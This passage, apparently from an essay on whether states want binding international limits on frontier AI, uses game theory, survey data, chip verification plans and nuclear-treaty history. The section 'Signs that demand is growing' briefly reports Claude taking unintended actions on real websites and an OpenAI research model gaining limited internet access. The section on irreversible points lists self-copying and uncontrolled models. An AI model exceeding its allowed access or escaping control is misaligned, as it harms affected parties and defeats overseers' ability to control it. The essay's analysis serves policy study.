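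Middle powers are hard to place in one box. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have technical capacity and enough flexibility to deal with both great powers. Tran describes three strategies:

- delaying commitments while it is unclear which technologies and rules will prevail
- aligning with one side on some issues only
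- translating between rival sets of rules.

Tran adds that the United States and China cannot reliably verify each other's AI capabilities, so a trusted third country might certify or audit systems for both. Middle powers therefore have a strategic reason to want governance, because a regime would need their services. However, all three have since moved towards Washington on supply chains by signing the San Francisco Declaration, and none was among WAICO's signatories in July. That fits selective alignment, but it may make them less acceptable to China as certifiers or auditors.

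Poorer states fit the grid worst. They train no frontier models, so limits would do them little direct harm, and they may have weaker defences than rich countries against threats such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. If their governments felt vulnerable, they would count as pushers on the grid. But they have pushed much harder for access than for limits.

### Why many states ask for access first

The grid was made for pollution, where countries have only harm to fear. With AI, a poor country may also fear being left without the technology. Its government can already see a shortage of computers, electricity, data and trained people, whereas a catastrophe caused by a frontier model is uncertain and would probably begin in another country. Natorski finds that international texts commonly treat the AI era as inevitable. A government that accepts this is more likely to ask how to take part in AI than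 how to slow it down.

Free-riding is another reason. If the United States and China made their models safer, every country would benefit, whether or not it had campaigned for this. But training programmes and computing centres go to particular countries. Suppose a safety agreement would be worth 50 units to a poor state and a computing centre would be worth 5. The same diplomatic effort could raise the chance of the agreement by 1 percentage point or the chance of the centre by 40. Lobbying for the agreement would then gain the state 0.5 units on average, and lobbying for the centre would gain it 2, so the government will lobby for the centre even though the agreement would be worth ten times as much.

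The same government may also suspect that limits would preserve the existing ranking of countries. The nuclear non-proliferation regime allows five states to keep weapons that the others have promised not to acquire, and rules that stopped newcomers from training large models could look similar. China appeals to this concern. In its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* (2026), the spokesman argued that every country has a right to the basic capabilities for independent AI development and called for respect for "digital sovereignty".

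Poor countries make such requests partly for functional reasons, because they cannot solve the shortage alone, and partly for normative ones, because they consider the present distribution unfair. It is unclear how much anyone will pay to meet these requests. In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a fund of $3 billion to build skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. That is small compared with what leading companies spend on AI, so a failure to raise it would be better evidence of how strong donors' demand is than the 2024 consensus was.

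### Trading access for limits

Benefit-sharing means giving states that lack advanced AI some of its benefits, such as computing time, models or income. In principle, this could persuade them to join a stricter regime, as the ozone treaty's fund and the nuclear regime's help with civilian technology gave states a reason to join those regimes.

Suppose a regime requires members to inspect the large data centres on their territory. A poorer state loses 3 units of value by complying and gains 0.5 from its own improved safety, so inspection alone leaves it worse off. If members also receive AI services worth 5 units, the state gains 2.5 overall by joining.

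Suppose a rival group offers services worth 4 units with no inspections. If the state has to choose, it joins the rival. To win it back, the stricter regime would have to raise the value of its services from 5 units to more than 6.5. If the state can join both, the services will overlap and might be worth only 6 units together. Adding the stricter regime would then bring 2 more units of services and 0.5 of safety but impose a burden of 3, so the state would still decline.

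Competition between suppliers can therefore undermine the exchange. Guey and colleagues describe WAICO's design as a wager that many states will prefer an organisation whose only membership condition is sovereignty. WAICO and Pax Silica do not yet offer packages as clear as those in the example, but Kazakhstan's membership of both suggests that governments can shop around. The exchange would work much better if the United States and China attached the same conditions to what they provide.

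A regime can withdraw an online service from a member that breaks the rules, but it cannot recall a model that anyone can download. Open-source AI, which WAICO intends to support, may help poor countries more than a conditional service would, but it gives them no reason to accept inspections because non-members receive it as well.

Sharing technology can also spread the danger that the regime is meant to control. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test shows the risk of sharing technology that has both civilian and military uses, although it was not a failure of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain, because India had not joined the treaty. Access to a medical or agricultural AI model would carry less risk than access to a large general-purpose computing centre, but would probably be worth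 less to the recipient.

Benefit-sharing could make a regime broader and fairer, and discourage companies from moving risky work to countries without rules. But it cannot replace the consent of the leading AI states, which already have the benefits on offer.

### What the public wants

Governments may not ask for what their citizens want. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each country's sample had at least 2,000 people and matched the population by age, gender and education.

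Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal favoured innovation or safety, put governments or companies in charge, and set national or international rules. This design, called a conjoint experiment, let them estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

Safety had by far the largest effect. People chose proposals that favoured safety about 56 per cent of the time and those that favoured innovation about 44 per cent, a difference of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were roughly 3 points each. The preference for international rules was stronger for warfare than for workplaces or policing, as a functional theory would predict, since military AI has the most obvious effects across borders.

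The average hides a difference that matters for treaties:

| Country | Safety or innovation? | National or international rules? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety | No clear preference |
| China | No statistically significant preference | National |
| Germany, United Kingdom | Safety | International |
| Brazil, South Africa | Safety, less strongly | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | International |

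International rules are least popular in the two countries whose participation matters most. Support for regulating AI at all was high everywhere but lowest in India and South Africa. This is consistent with the idea that people in developing countries feel less threatened by AI or more in need of it. It does not support the view that their governments are ignoring strong public demand for limits.

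The survey measures preferences better than demand. Respondents could choose a safer proposal without giving anything up, and nobody asked whether they would accept more expensive services, slower growth or foreign inspections. "International" rules could also mean either a treaty with a rival or an agreement among allies against it. The large sample makes the averages precise, but it doesn't show what people would sacrifice for safety. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did. If governments listen most to these people, policy may favour innovation more than the average citizen would like.

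### An election about AI at home

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, on electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and on children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

AI probably did not decide the election result. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), it swayed few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, groups that favoured safety did well, and strong federal legislation became much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature.

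Voters were mostly demanding national rules. Congress can deal with electricity bills or children's chatbots without consulting another country, so a candidate can promise to do so without supporting a treaty. The election is therefore good evidence that some American voters want constraints on AI companies, but weak evidence that they want international ones.

National rules could still create demand for international ones, as the American ban on foreign bribery did. If the new Congress seems likely to pass domestic rules, some American AI companies may begin to ask for rules that also bind their Chinese competitors. They may just as easily ask Congress to wait until China acts, which would cost them less.

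## Would the leading AI states accept binding limits?

Rules that also bound Chinese companies would need Beijing's consent, and Beijing would want American companies bound in return. An agreement between the United States and China to restrain frontier AI would matter more than any other. It is also the hardest case for demand-based theories, because each government would give up something it values highly without being sure that the other would do the same.

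### The race as a game

Suppose two governments can each either restrain their most advanced AI work or race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. If either or both race, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster that would reduce each state's payoff by 20, which lowers each state's expected payoff by 20*p*.

| | B restrains | B races |
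|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −20*p*, 5 − 20*p* |
| **A races** | 5 − 20*p*, −20*p* | 1 − 20*p*, 1 − 20*p* |

If B races, A is 1 unit better off racing too, whatever the value of *p*, because A's restraint would not remove the danger. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 − 20*p* by racing. The two payoffs are equal when *p* is 10 per cent.

| What a state gets | If *p* is 5% | If *p* is 20% |
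|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 1 |
| Both race | 0 | −3 |
| It is left behind | −1 | −4 |

At 5 per cent this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whatever the rival does (4 beats 3, and 0 beats −1), so both states race and get 0 when they could have had 3 by both restraining themselves. At 20 per cent it is a stag hunt. Each state restrains itself if it is sure the other will, since 3 beats 1, but races if it expects the other to race, since −3 beats −4.

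A state does not need to be sure that its rival will restrain itself. If *q* is the chance that the rival does, restraint is at least as good as racing when *q* is at least 1/(20*p* − 1). This threshold is 83 per cent when *p* is 11 per cent, 50 per cent when *p* is 15 per cent, and 33 per cent when *p* is 20 per cent.

Information about the rival is therefore most valuable just above the threshold. At 5 per cent, a government would still race even if it knew for certain that its rival would hold back. At 11 per cent, it would switch from racing to holding back if inspections raised its confidence in the rival's restraint from 70 to 90 per cent.

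The payoffs are invented, and 10 per cent has no special significance. The threshold is the extra gain from racing alone (5 − 3 = 2) divided by the loss from a disaster (20). If the loss were 200, the threshold would be 1 per cent. Two governments could therefore agree on the probability of a disaster and still play different games, because one expects it to be much worse.

### Both governments have to believe it

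If A puts the risk at 20 per cent and B puts it at 5 per cent, B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, even though it expects a payoff of −3. Both will also race if both believe the risk is 20 per cent but each sees only a 25 per cent chance that the other believes the same, because each needs 33 per cent confidence to hold back.

Talking can help in the second situation, but only to a limited extent, because a government that intends to race benefits if its rival holds back, and so has a reason to sound alarmed whatever it believes. A government is more convincing when it makes a sacrifice, such as pausing its own work or letting foreigners inspect it.

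Accidents could also change beliefs, though not necessarily both governments' at once. Suppose AI is either fairly safe, with a 2 per cent risk of disaster, or dangerous, with a 30 per cent risk. A serious incident is three times as likely if AI is dangerous. Government A initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, while government B thinks the chance is 5 per cent.

| Estimated risk of disaster | A | B |
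|---|---|---|
| Before any incident | 8% | 3% |
| After one incident | 14% | 6% |
| After two incidents | 21% | 11% |

After one incident, A would restrain if B did, but B would still race. After two, each would restrain if the other did, but B would need to be about 83 per cent sure that A would. A series of incidents could therefore make both governments want an agreement and still not lead to one without good verification.

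### Signs that demand is growing

Much of the recent evidence of danger comes from the companies themselves. In October 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI, its main American competitor, reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

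Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Anthropic raised "existential" dangers in the prospectus for its share sale. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that employees at both companies reportedly worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. A pause delays a company's work, so it is better evidence of concern than a warning. But these companies paused for days or weeks, on terms they set themselves, and no government had to give anything up.

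The two governments have also started to talk. President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and specialists disagreed about the visit's value. Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels for dialogue uncertain.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Less than a week later, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced one. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Some people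 compared the channel to the Cold War's red telephone, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating.

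Bessent said in November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange is close to what a stag hunt requires, because if American and Chinese experts ran the same tests and got the same alarming results, each government would have a better idea of what the other believed.

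Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but there is no mention of military AI or guardrails. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

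These talks are evidence of demand for information rather than for binding limits. An incident channel, like the early notification treaty that followed Chernobyl, lets governments learn of accidents without limiting what anyone may build. The military promise comes closer to a constraint, but it changes little if neither side was planning to hand major operations over to machines. Presidents Biden and Xi had made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024.

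### Reasons to keep racing

The American government objects to limits mainly because it believes they would make the country lose its lead in AI. During the September summit Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent, who negotiated the incident channel, argues that American companies must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

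That argument is stronger than it appears in the game above, which treats one racer as being as dangerous as two. A state that is far ahead may be able to slow down and test its models. If a lone racer brings only half the risk, racing alone is worth 5 − 10*p*, which is less than the payoff from mutual restraint only when *p* is above 20 per cent. Between 10 and 20 per cent, the game is chicken: each state would rather give way than have both race, but wants the other to give way. At 15 per cent, a state gets 3.5 by racing alone, 3 if both restrain, −1.5 if left behind and −2 if both race. A government confident of winning would press on and wait for its rival to yield.

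The argument is weak because it assumes that the leader will use its lead for safety. Trump has said he wants to preserve the lead, and companies within the leading country also compete with one another. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in January 2026 that they favoured a slower pace, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

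Concern about relative gains makes agreement harder, even if a treaty would benefit both countries. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Americans could call a common ceiling unfair because it would stop them while China caught up, while the Chinese could object that a freeze at current levels would unfairly preserve the gap. Each country could sincerely prefer no treaty to the version the other favors.

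Military demand makes racing more valuable. In January 2026 the American defence secretary ordered the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Singh (2026) objects that the order takes an AI arms race for granted. She also complains that nobody outside the AI laboratories can measure who is winning, so the figures come from companies that profit from the race. If she is right, governments may be poorly informed about the size of the lead as well as the danger.

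Officials in Beijing have dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and see calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, a chairman of the technology company Huawei, instead wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that worries American companies. Thorbecke adds that the American incidents are making it harder for China to treat the danger as an American obsession. But if Chinese developers conclude that serious risks appear only at the frontier, they may see a reason to reach it first and worry about those risks later.

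Chip controls are the clearest practical sign of distrust. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best China could buy with a licence. A rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting extended licensing to chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). China has criticised such controls for constraining its companies.

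Bessent left the controls out of his September proposal for the alert system. This probably made the proposal easier to accept, since the two sides could discuss accidents without settling their biggest dispute. Leaving the controls out would not work for binding limits, because access to chips is the obvious side-payment that Washington could offer Beijing, and negotiators cannot trade it if the talks exclude it.

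For now, the evidence against a deal is stronger because it comes from policies that cost money. Washington gives up chip sales and spends heavily on military AI, while the dialogue commits it to very little. Both governments appear to be acting as though the risk were below the threshold, whatever their leaders say about human control.

### Checking compliance through chips

If both governments changed their minds, each would still have to check what the other was doing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) offers the most detailed plan among recent papers, building on an earlier proposal by Barnett's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. States would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. They would gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips, and restrict research that made the limit less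 effective. People could keep using existing models.

The plan concentrates on training because it is easier to detect than running a model. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors would have a manageable number of places to watch.

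Verification can help even when *p* is below 10 per cent, if it is quick. Let *d* be the chance that B discovers A's secret race early enough to resume racing on equal terms. If *p* is 5 per cent, A gets 4 if B does not discover the race in time and 0 if it does, or 4 × (1 − *d*) on average. That is less than the 3 A gets from restraint once *d* is above 25 per cent. B's threat to resume racing is what deters A, so verification fails if A can build an unbeatable lead before B notices. Above 10 per cent, inspection works without this threat, because each state wants to restrain itself and only needs to know that the other is doing so.

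A state must also convince its rival that it has no hidden chips, which is harder than showing the ones it has. Armed forces may keep chips at secret sites and refuse to admit inspectors. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Satellite images, electricity use and sales records could help reveal some of the chips that inspections miss. As a last resort, states could switch their chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the income from running them.

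The nuclear test ban negotiations of 1963 are less encouraging. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that early that year, the disagreement between Washington and Moscow over a complete ban came down to the number of yearly inspections on each other's soil. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could monitor from a distance, but not underground tests. An AI treaty might similarly cover large commercial data centres and leave out military ones. It would be worth having only if the exempt sites were too small to train a dangerous model.

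The ceiling on computing would also become less effective as methods improved. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A dangerous model that needs 100 times the permitted amount today would fit under the ceiling in about four years at the slower rate, or just over one year at the faster rate. The plan therefore restricts research as well. Inspectors would have to interview scientists about their work, which is much more intrusive than counting chips and would be of little use if AI systems were doing the research.

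### How an agreement would end

The rational design studies found that uncertainty makes states want flexible agreements, so both governments would care how a limit on AI could end. Finke looked at how eight arrangements on arms, the climate and the ozone layer can end. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied state can leave, and none sets out the conditions under which its purpose would be achieved and its limits would lapse.

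That would not suit AI, where governments would be giving up large benefits and would want them back once development was safe. Each simple rule for ending the limits has a flaw. If they ended after a period without accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. If a council of experts decided, governments might feel they had surrendered too much control. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the last year preparing to race.

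Finke recommends combining these methods. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The notice period is meant to let members stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete.

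The proposal has a serious gap. A state that wanted to race could reject every set of conditions, refuse the extension and be free after five years. It could also prepare quietly and then give notice under the withdrawal clause. Finke would leave that clause out if no outsider could develop frontier AI.

States have used exit clauses to leave earlier arms treaties when they no longer wanted the limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships, but Japan gave notice in 1934 and the limits ended two years later. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences that the treaty forbade. Stricter wording probably would not have kept either state in. Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Good exit terms may help governments that already want a treaty to sign one, but they cannot make governments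 fear AI enough to want one.

### If the means of restraint disappear

Governments might also come to want limits after it is too late to impose them. Barnett describes 15 ways in which this could happen and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse:

- continued progress in training methods
- new approaches that need much less computing
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
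- the public release or theft of such a model
- the release of a model that can survive and copy itself without human help.

A trained model is a file that thieves or employees can copy. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on a small portable drive. A state that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rival that no copy remained. Inspectors would then have to monitor every group of chips that could run the model, not just the few places that could train one.

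This gives a government a reason to act before it is convinced of the danger. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance that both states will one day put the risk at 20 per cent. If they did, an agreement would be worth 6 units to it, the difference between 3 and −3. If tracking chips today raised by 50 percentage points the chance that such an agreement would still be possible, tracking would be worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.3 units. A sceptical government should therefore fund tracking if it costs less than 0.3 units.

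Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. That uncertainty makes the case for early action sound, but the case is hard to use in politics because officials cannot say how much time they have. The paper also recommends measures that work against each other, such as export controls to keep chipmaking in few hands and diplomacy to build trust with China. China regards such controls as an attempt to hold it back, and Bessent says the Chinese are already trying to develop their own chips. If they succeed, there will be more factories to monitor, and monitoring will be harder to arrange because there will be less trust.

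### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to dispose of them once international controls were working. President Truman's representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no great power could veto the punishment.

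Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and controls would come afterwards. The veto would stay. At the end of December ten of the commission's twelve members approved the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because Moscow could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

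The United States and the Soviet Union were each asking the other to risk being left behind. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check on Soviet work. An AI treaty would raise the same problem of who moves first. China would be unlikely to accept inspectors while chip controls kept it behind, and the United States would be unlikely to lift the controls before the inspectors arrived. The usual remedy is to exchange small steps, so that neither side is badly exposed at any stage.

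The comparison between AI today and the atomic bomb in 1946 is imperfect. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb, and the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept permanent second place. China is only months behind the United States in AI, so limits would leave it closer to equal. Governments controlled the bomb, whereas private companies develop frontier AI and sell it to millions of customers, which makes stopping much more expensive.

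AI also differs from nuclear weapons in whom it endangers. A bomb mainly threatens the people it is aimed at, so a government could feel safer for having one, but a frontier model that escaped control could harm the country that built it. This is the best reason to think that an AI race could be a stag hunt, in which the leader restrains itself out of self-interest. However, people in 1946 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and there has been no AI disaster on that scale.

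After 1946 the superpowers had time to try again, and they limited their nuclear weapons decades later, once both had large arsenals and had come close to war over Cuba. If Barnett is right that a dangerous AI model cannot be reliably deleted or contained, states may not be able to wait until they have built such models before agreeing on limits.

### What each theory predicts

The theories give different forecasts for the next few years, and events could count against each of them.

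| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Shared testing and incident reports come first. Limits follow only if both governments see a common danger and can check compliance cheaply. | Both governments accept the danger and have workable inspections, but refuse limits for years without a dispute over who gains. |
| Relative gains | Neither state accepts a limit that would help its rival catch up or stay ahead. | The United States accepts a ceiling that erodes its lead and receives nothing in return. |
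| Supply by great powers | Nothing binding happens without both states. If they agree, most others join. | Other states create limits that effectively bind American and Chinese developers. |
| Expert knowledge | Policy changes soon after American and Chinese scientists agree on a specific danger. | Scientists in both countries agree, and neither government moves. |
| Domestic politics | American policy changes with Congress, the presidency and what companies ask for. | American policy on a treaty stays the same after strict national rules and a change of president. |
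| Institutional growth | The dialogue gains staff, working groups and new tasks. | The dialogue stops meeting, or meets for years without taking on anything new. |

The most probable outcome seems to be no binding limits before 2029. Most of these theories are consistent with that, so another year without a treaty would provide little evidence for choosing between them. A serious AI accident that harmed both countries would provide much more, because it could change beliefs quickly while barely changing the balance of power. If both governments then called the danger unacceptable and developed inspections they trusted, but still failed to agree because of who would be ahead, the theory of relative gains would have explained the most important case better than the functional theory. If they agreed to limits that narrowed the American lead, relative gains would have mattered less than realists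 expect.
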